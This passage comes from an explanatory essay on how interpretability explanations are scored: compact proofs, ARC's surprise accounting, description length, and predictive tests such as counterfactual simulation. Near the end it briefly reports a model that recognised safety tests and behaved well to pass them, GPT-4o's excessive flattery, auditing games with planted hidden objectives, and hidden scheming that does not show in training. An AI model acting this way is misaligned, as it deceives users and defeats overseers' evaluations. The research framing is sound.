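| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but treat related terms separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Use the whole explanation and approximate the direct path, with a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The explanation first makes the proof about four million times shorter, with a loss of less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 points.

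The 34.9% figure results from a proof losing track of how terms are connected. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two terms. On some inputs they are 0 and 10, and on others 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each term separately can guarantee only a sum of 0. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the loss by moving the shared part of one term into the other before taking the minimums.

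They also found some evidence that the score tracks the quality of the explanation. Several proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single dominant pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks in which that pattern was more dominant, but the pattern's dominance accounted for at most 41% of the variation in the bounds.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to extending the method. The attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together, and the simple pattern fits their product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. A sum of 10,000 independent errors of +0.01 or −0.01 is typically about 1 in magnitude, but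 a proof must allow for 100 if it can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors partly cancel.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to an MLP layer. Their network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had shown that the MLP layer turns waves of one frequency into waves of twice that frequency, but only by running it on every input. In Yip and colleagues' explanation, each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is the required wave. This predicts that the phase of each neuron's output weights should be double that of its input weights, which held almost exactly. They used the explanation to bound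 the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers. However, they counted any bound below 100% relative error as meaningful, which is a low standard.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models, and tries instead to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to score any causal-mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. But every such proof needs a formal definition of success and of the inputs, which is available for finding the largest of four numbers but not for answering a question helpfully.

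### Presuming independence until someone finds a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every interaction between parts, including accidental ones, and that proving a lack of structure is very hard. ARC instead wants estimates that assume no structure until someone points it out.

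*Research update* gives a simple example of estimates that, unlike a proof, are open to revision. The task is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 brings it back to 90.

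The researcher supplies a network's weights and whatever structure they have found, and gets back an estimate of some behaviour. ARC's estimate for the networks that find the largest of several numbers was much closer to their true accuracy than the proved bounds were. ARC approximated the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case.

ARC also proposes a score for these explanations, called surprise accounting:

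total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. A final OR gate joins its top and bottom halves, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output could equally well have been FALSE, this is 256 bits of surprise.

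| What the explanation points out | Its own bits | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves are also related | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits. The last explanation removes the remaining surprise because it shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, and one of two opposites must be TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, so a researcher who judged each discovery separately might discard a necessary part of the explanation.

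The first bit in the table is the information needed to specify that a gate is an OR when AND was equally likely. If the designer had been equally likely to choose any of 16 kinds of gate, specifying the OR would take 4 bits. The totals therefore depend on which circuits someone considers possible beforehand.

### What random weights leave out

ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Earlier research by current and former ARC members, discussed in the talk *Low probability estimation*, had found that estimates based on a model's internals beat naive sampling at predicting rare outputs. The new goal is more general. ARC conjectures that for any network design, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random weights.

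ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. In ARC's latest overview, a personal account, one of its researchers illustrates this with the whole numbers up to about a billion (2³⁰). Each number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average. If 1,000 numbers are checked and 520 get +1 while 480 get −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator treats the unseen values as independent with an average of zero, so it counts only the known surplus of 40 and gives 40/2³⁰, or almost zero.

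For MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. It describes the activations in one layer by their averages, variances and more complex statistics, then uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer.

The result concerns an average over random weights, and training doesn't choose weights at random. Suppose a harmful output gets through only if two internal checks both fail, and each fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on one input in a million. But training may have made both checks rely on the same feature, because that was good enough for the training data. They would then fail together, on one input in 1,000. Each check's own failure rate is the same in both cases, so measuring those rates can't distinguish them. Training creates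 such dependence whenever it adjusts several parts for their joint effect, so the presumption of independence is least reliable for the mechanisms researchers most want to explain.

ARC plans to watch training, record each new structure as it appears, and pass it to the estimator as advice. It wants to start during training partly because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only its inputs and outputs, and analysing finished weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of converting structure into advice, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot.

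*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the related difficulty that a model's hidden scheming makes no difference to its performance in training, and neither do countless other things. A search for explanations would have to use its limited capacity on the scheming without wasting it on the rest. In 2026 a commenter who had returned to ARC replied that the group's answers had become much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting.

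Each heuristic estimate is easy to test by comparing it with the network's behaviour, but the general framework is harder to refute. ARC holds that whenever an estimate fails badly, some structure explains the failure, so a defender can always reply that the right advice is still missing. Counting the bits in the advice limits this defence, because advice that uses as many bits as it saves doesn't explain anything.

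### Counting the bits

The same accounting works for any record of a network's behaviour. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no answer to each of 1,000 inputs. A table of the answers costs 1,000 bits. Now suppose that a rule, written in 40 bits, gets all but 10 answers right. To recover the exact table, a reader also needs the exceptions:

- The number of exceptions lies between 0 and 1,000, so stating it costs log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits.
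- There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 1,000, so identifying the right set costs about 78 bits.

The total is 40 + 10 + 78 = 128 bits, a saving of 872. Statisticians call this approach minimum description length. Exceptions lengthen the description, and with about 375 of them the 40-bit rule would save nothing.

The saving also measures how much the explanation rules out. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2¹²⁹ descriptions of 128 bits or less, so at most one table in 2⁸⁷¹ has a description this short. Almost any other set of answers would have refuted the claim that 128 bits are enough. But a short description of the answers doesn't reveal the mechanism. The shortest description of the outputs of ARC's circuit is "always TRUE", which takes very few bits and doesn't describe the gates. To score an explanation of the mechanism, researchers have to include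 activations or the results of interventions in the record.

A new term can shorten a description only if the description uses it more than once. If an expression such as a weighted sum takes 30 bits to write out and its name takes 6, the definition takes 36 bits because it contains both.

| Uses | Written out each time | With a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 bits | 42 bits |
| 2 | 60 bits | 48 bits |
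| 10 | 300 bits | 96 bits |

The definition is still conservative, and ten uses save 204 bits only because the same sum really does recur in ten places.

Sparse autoencoders need far more reuse before they shorten the total description. Take a layer with 1,000 activations of 8 bits each, and an autoencoder with 64,000 features, of which 32 are active on any token. Listing the activations takes 8,000 bits per token. Identifying the 32 active features and giving their strengths takes about 32 × (16 + 8) = 768 bits, or 7,232 fewer. But the features' directions contain 64 million numbers, or 512 million bits at 8 bits each, so the autoencoder shortens the total only after about 71,000 tokens. This figure excludes the bits needed to correct the autoencoder's reconstruction errors. If those corrections took more than 7,232 bits per token, the autoencoder would never shorten the description.

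All these totals depend on the description language. If the network answers "yes" to prime numbers, the rule is short in a language with a word for "prime" and longer in one where division has to be defined first. The theoretical ideal, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and it also depends on the language. For any two general programming languages, the shortest lengths differ by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. A difference of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a record of a billion answers but can reverse any comparison for a table of 1,000.

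Kolmogorov complexity counts noise as well as structure. A random string needs the longest program, yet, as ARC points out, "it's random" covers everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures the pattern. In the example with 1,000 answers, that part is roughly the 40-bit rule, and the 88 bits for exceptions are noise.

A researcher who chooses the language after seeing the data can make any explanation look short. For example, a one-bit symbol for the network's complete table of answers shrinks the description from 1,000 bits to 1. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the language before they collect the data and counting the full definition of any word they add afterwards as part of the description. Defining the symbol would then add 1,000 bits.

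## Predicting what the network does on new inputs

A 40-bit rule that reproduces 990 of 1,000 recorded answers may still give the wrong answer for a new input. Prediction is the most demanding test of an explanation because the researcher must commit to a result before seeing it. But a correct prediction is weak evidence if a rival explanation or a much simpler method would have led to the same prediction.

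### A case on which two explanations disagree

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that translates from English into Spanish. The Spanish translation of "The doctor lost a stethoscope" has to mark the doctor as male or female, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If the neuron detects doctors, the model has a bias. If it detects men, it may be doing its job. Both explanations fit any number of sentences like the training data, but they lead to different predictions for sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

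| New sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his stethoscope | active | active |
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | active | inactive |
| The nurse lost his stethoscope | inactive | active |

The first sentence is new but doesn't help decide between the two. Most scores for feature labels have a similar weakness, because the unseen passages they use come from the same text collections as the passages used to write the labels.

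A sound test of this kind goes as follows:

1. Write down the explanation, including any learned map or threshold, and stop changing it.
2. Find inputs or interventions for which it predicts something that a rival or a plain baseline does not.
3. Record the prediction and the result that would count as a failure.
4. Run the network and report every result.
5. If the explanation changes afterwards, test the new version on new cases.

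The test can mislead if researchers choose or revise a claim after seeing the results. If they try many features on the same test cases and keep the best, it may have scored well by chance, as in the salmon's scan. With 20 useless features that guess independently on 100 yes-or-no cases, there is about a 44% chance that at least one is right 60 times or more. Testing the best feature on another 100 cases would reveal that it is useless. Revising the claim afterwards causes the same problem. If the neuron turns out to be inactive for the female doctor, the claim "it detects doctors, unless the sentence contains 'her'" fits the results but hasn't yet predicted any new ones.

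### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Jing Huang, who led the 2023 audit of neuron labels, later tested whether knowing a model's mechanism helps to predict its mistakes. The experiments in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) mostly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks for which researchers had already proposed at least part of an algorithm. One task asks whether the price of an item lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers "yes" if both are true.

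The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate these intermediate values on ordinary prompts. They then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the sign for lira, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the changed prompt and record the intermediate value.
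2. Copy this value into runs on k ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how many of these runs now give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

score = (runs that give the predicted answer) / k

A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer by the usual algorithm, so the answer is probably wrong. In the simplest version, the predicted answer is the model's answer to the changed prompt, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

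One baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. Another was a linear probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, usually using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
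|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the bounds? | Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who receives the object? | Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| Recall a fact | Different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Answer an exam question | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction | Reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

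Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten changed tasks, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of earlier methods. On the original prompts for the price task, the last-token probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation, 0.955 to 0.907, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. The probe had learned something that correlated with right answers on dollar prompts but had little to do with how the model finds them.

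Huang and colleagues also found that intermediate values with higher interchange intervention accuracy tended to predict mistakes better, except when the accuracy was near 100%. Some values in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes wrong later. So even near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not guarantee that an explanation will predict mistakes well.

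These results are among the best evidence that a mechanism found on one set of inputs can help predict the model's behavior on others. The prediction is fairly coarse, since it covers whether an answer will be wrong but not what the model will answer instead. It also depends on how much of the mechanism is known. For the exam questions, the "algorithm" covers little more than the multiple-choice format, and on the original questions the model's own confidence was a slightly better predictor (0.810 against 0.785).

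### Six months after August

An explanation that names intermediate values can make more exact predictions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Their explanation is that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 as in ordinary addition, and only then turns 14 into February. Earlier work had found that the model's activations for the months form a circle, which would suggest a different method, moving six steps around the circle.

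Both explanations predict the answer "February". To tell them apart, the researchers copied activations between different kinds of question, using the directions that alignment search had found for the answers.

| Test | What base-10 addition predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from "six months after August" into an addition problem | 14 | The predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month |
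| Copy from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months | February | The predicted month about as often as the model normally gets such questions right |
| Change the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 | June instead of July | Probability moves to the intended month, with the features scaled up tenfold |

The first test gives the clearest evidence. Two questions can have the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, which both lead to March. These sums are the same point on a circle of 12 months, but the copied activations produced different numbers for them. The model also sometimes fails on questions like "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. For months questions that it answered wrongly, the copied activations still gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, which no one could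 have known from its answers alone.

Probes also found the circle too late in the network to fit the rival explanation. The model combines its two inputs around layer 18, but at the token where it does so, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

Since alignment search can find false features, good results on swaps alone would not be enough. But Feucht and colleagues trained the directions separately for each task, so the swaps between tasks were a new kind of test. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, that write to the directions for addition. Ablating these 28 lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other MLP neurons in the layer left it at 86%. By contrast, ablating the false carry feature in *Parasite Features* had hardly affected addition.

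Some answers were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, which nobody had predicted. The researchers suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because the sums are always small. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. They also counted these answers as successes in the 60% figure. If the explanation is right, the error should become rarer when the copied sum comes from ordinary addition, where the hundreds digit matters. The weekday tests were less strict than the month tests because the researchers used other experiments to choose the number for each weekday.

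The account also doesn't explain how the model converts 14 into February, and it doesn't cover questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?" The base-10 mechanism may work differently on those questions, or not work at all.

### Four thresholds, one of them missed

A prediction is harder to reinterpret if the researcher sets the passing score in advance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, set four thresholds before analyzing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, small enough that he could assign every weight a role. The network reads strings of brackets and reports, among other things, how many are still open.

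| Quantity | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence of the network's output probabilities from the right answers | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Squared difference between the network's weights and the weights in the explanation | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activation | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablating a component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

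The explanation passed three tests and narrowly missed the fourth, but McCann himself calls the three passes trivial. His explanation consists of the trained network's own weights, slightly rearranged and annotated, so a difference of zero was certain. The two correlations were also certain to be high, because they use integrated gradients, a method that follows a component's effect step by step from its average activation to its actual one. The total must mathematically equal the measured effect, apart from a small error from the step size.

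McCann had originally planned to use an approximation that needed less compute, but it failed. Across five versions of the network, its predictions had correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects. He then replaced the method and kept the threshold. He had good technical reasons and reported the change openly, but because he changed the method after a failure, the test was no longer the one for which he had set the threshold in advance.

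The threshold was missed but could have been met. However, it applies only to outputs. Any algorithm that gives the right answers would have received the same score, so meeting the threshold would not have supported this mechanism over another. The test can at least detect a faulty network. When McCann altered a copy so that it confused neighbouring bracket depths, the divergence became nearly 1,000 times larger.

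He got a more informative result by using the first network to predict the effects of components in four others, trained from different random starting weights. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below 0.99, even after he aligned the networks as closely as he could. So an accurate description of one network's components was a poor guide to another's, although the networks' outputs were nearly the same.

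These failures led McCann to hypothesize that separately trained networks compute the same thing in coordinates that differ by a rotation. He tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version reconstructed the later layers of the others worse than guessing the average activation would. After he rotated the activations to match, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

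This is a good way to treat a failure, but the support is weaker than it looks from those percentages. On the small networks, an autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features match. When McCann compared how active each feature was in two versions of Pythia, the average correlation after rotation was only between 0.25 and 0.44.

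### Beating a simple method

A practical task can show whether an explanation adds anything to what people could predict without it. Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to do well on one such task, training probes that still work on new kinds of text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise French, and most of the French training passages happen to be recipes. An ordinary probe may partly learn to recognise cooking, and then fail on French news. A probe that uses only a few labeled features from a sparse autoencoder should be safer, because the researcher can see whether it relies on a feature for French or one for food.

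Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that probes built from sparse autoencoders would do better on new kinds of data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) wrote that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false", since the probes generally did not do better. Lee and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from earlier work by Kantamneni, Karvonen and others. Sparse autoencoders showed promise when data were scarce or corrupted, and could help find mislabelled examples, but they often failed when the data changed.

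In August 2026, a larger comparison, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), collected surprising behaviour from language models and investigated its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that the function randomNum(max, min) returns in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

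Experiments like this one provide questions with known answers. The researchers gave another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by at most 15. The edits that failed were also plausible, because an investigator had thought them worth trying.

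In some runs, the predicting model could also use one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder with labeled features. None of them improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also let Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

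The tools affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it. Their output usually mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included such a link in only 0.6% of cases. A description that mentions both parameter names and a numerical range is compatible with either outcome of renaming the parameters, so even if it is true, it has no empirical content for that question.

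Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because a predictor that could intervene might simply approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to methods like counterfactual simulation. It shows only that these tools did not extract the necessary information in a form another model could use, not that the activations lack it.

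### Searching for a planted property

Interpretability tools have done better in blind audits. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden property, such as a secret objective or knowledge it does not reveal. Auditors who have not been told the property then try to find it, some with access to internal tools and some without. The auditors can't adjust their explanations to fit an answer they don't know, and those without the tools provide a baseline.

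Karvonen and colleagues report that the same kinds of tools that failed in their own test had clearly helped auditors in studies of this kind by Marks, Cywiński, Sheshadri and their colleagues. One possible reason they give is that a hidden property planted by researchers may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually during normal training. Researchers usually plant the property by training the network briefly on a narrow set of examples, and results can vary a great deal with how they do this.

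The two tests also require different information from a tool. An auditor mainly needs a hint about where to look, so output that mentions the right topic is enough. If a tool's output repeatedly mentions flattery, for example, the auditor can ask the model questions that invite flattery and see what happens. The predictor in the later study needed more than the right topic, because it had to decide whether one particular edit would change the model's behaviour without being able to check.

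An auditing game can show that a tool helps people find problems in a model, which is valuable when nobody knows what is wrong with it. It is weaker evidence that the tool's output correctly explains the model's behaviour, because a vague or partly false description can still help an auditor find the problem.

### Usefulness and mechanism

Some researchers think usefulness is the better standard. Nanda and colleagues say their team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses projects by whether they help with safety. They measure progress on proxy tasks, objective tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. They regret spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because they could not say what a smaller reconstruction error would allow anyone to do.

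Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of harmful behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team got this useful result without a full account of the mechanism. It is good evidence that the vector affects behaviour in tests. To check the stronger claim that the vector represents the model's recognition of tests, researchers can subtract unrelated vectors of the same size.

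*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the new approach but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift away from what they care about. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A commenter on the original post objected that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to say in advance what their theories would be good for.

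An older objection is that a model can predict correctly without having the right mechanism. In neuroscience, for example, neural networks predict how cells in the visual system respond to unfamiliar images much better than traditional models do. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that this doesn't settle whether the networks explain vision, because prediction and explanation are separate projects. What counts as an explanation depends on what people want explained and on which features of the model are supposed to match the brain.

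In interpretability research, too, a method can predict a network's behaviour without explaining it. When Huang's team changed the language of prompts that ask for facts, the model's confidence predicted its mistakes with a score of 0.908, close to the 0.939 for counterfactual simulation, but a confidence score does not describe how the model recalls facts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour, and the models became much better at it, even on prompts from a different source. But the models learned to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers do not claim that the models did so by examining their own activations.

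Conversely, a true mechanism may be too complicated to predict anything with, as in the extreme case of a complete trace of a network's arithmetic. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes the common worry that faithful explanations of larger systems must become too complex to be useful to people. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a short and accurate explanation exists.

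*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue, includes a disagreement about how much of a network's behaviour an explanation has to capture. One participant estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline, such as word frequencies, would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore seem nearly complete and still leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable. The same participant doubted that the "French neuron" is well understood, because it might do something inexplicable that occurs only in French text, and most of its value to the model might lie in the difference between its real activations and the ones its label predicts.

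The other side answered that the important differences between an older and a newer model may be concentrated in a few places, which researchers could explain without accounting for 99% of everything. Ablations also disrupt the network somewhat, so even a correct explanation might never reach that figure. This disagreement is partly testable, because an explanation that covers the crucial places should predict what the newer model gets right and the older one gets wrong.

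Potts, a co-author of Huang's, admits that interpretability has not yet improved safety as much as its supporters hoped. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without identifying any circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would put most of his immediate effort into adversarial testing. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects adversarial testing to become inadequate as the stakes rise.

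Lee and colleagues try to reconcile the two standards by arguing that rigorous interpretation is itself a form of evaluation. Two models can get the same benchmark score even if one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut. The benchmark will not reveal the difference unless someone thinks to include cases where the shortcut fails, and knowing the mechanism could suggest such cases. For example, a researcher who had never heard of gender bias in translation might notice that a model's features for professions and for gender overlap, and then write sentences about female doctors to see whether the model mistranslates them.

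On this view, a mechanism is useful because it helps people choose which tests to run, but only if claims about it are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its proponents think none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, meets all three standards. They also think claims about geometry are too vague until someone specifies the quantity to measure, such as the angle between two sets of features, because different quantities predict different failures.

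Huang's experiments come closest to this proposal, since a mechanism found on ordinary prompts helped to predict which of the model's answers to changed prompts would be wrong. But Huang's team started with well-studied tasks and chose changes that they had already seen lower the model's accuracy. The researcher in the translation example, by contrast, would have to use a mechanism to discover a kind of mistake that nobody had looked for.
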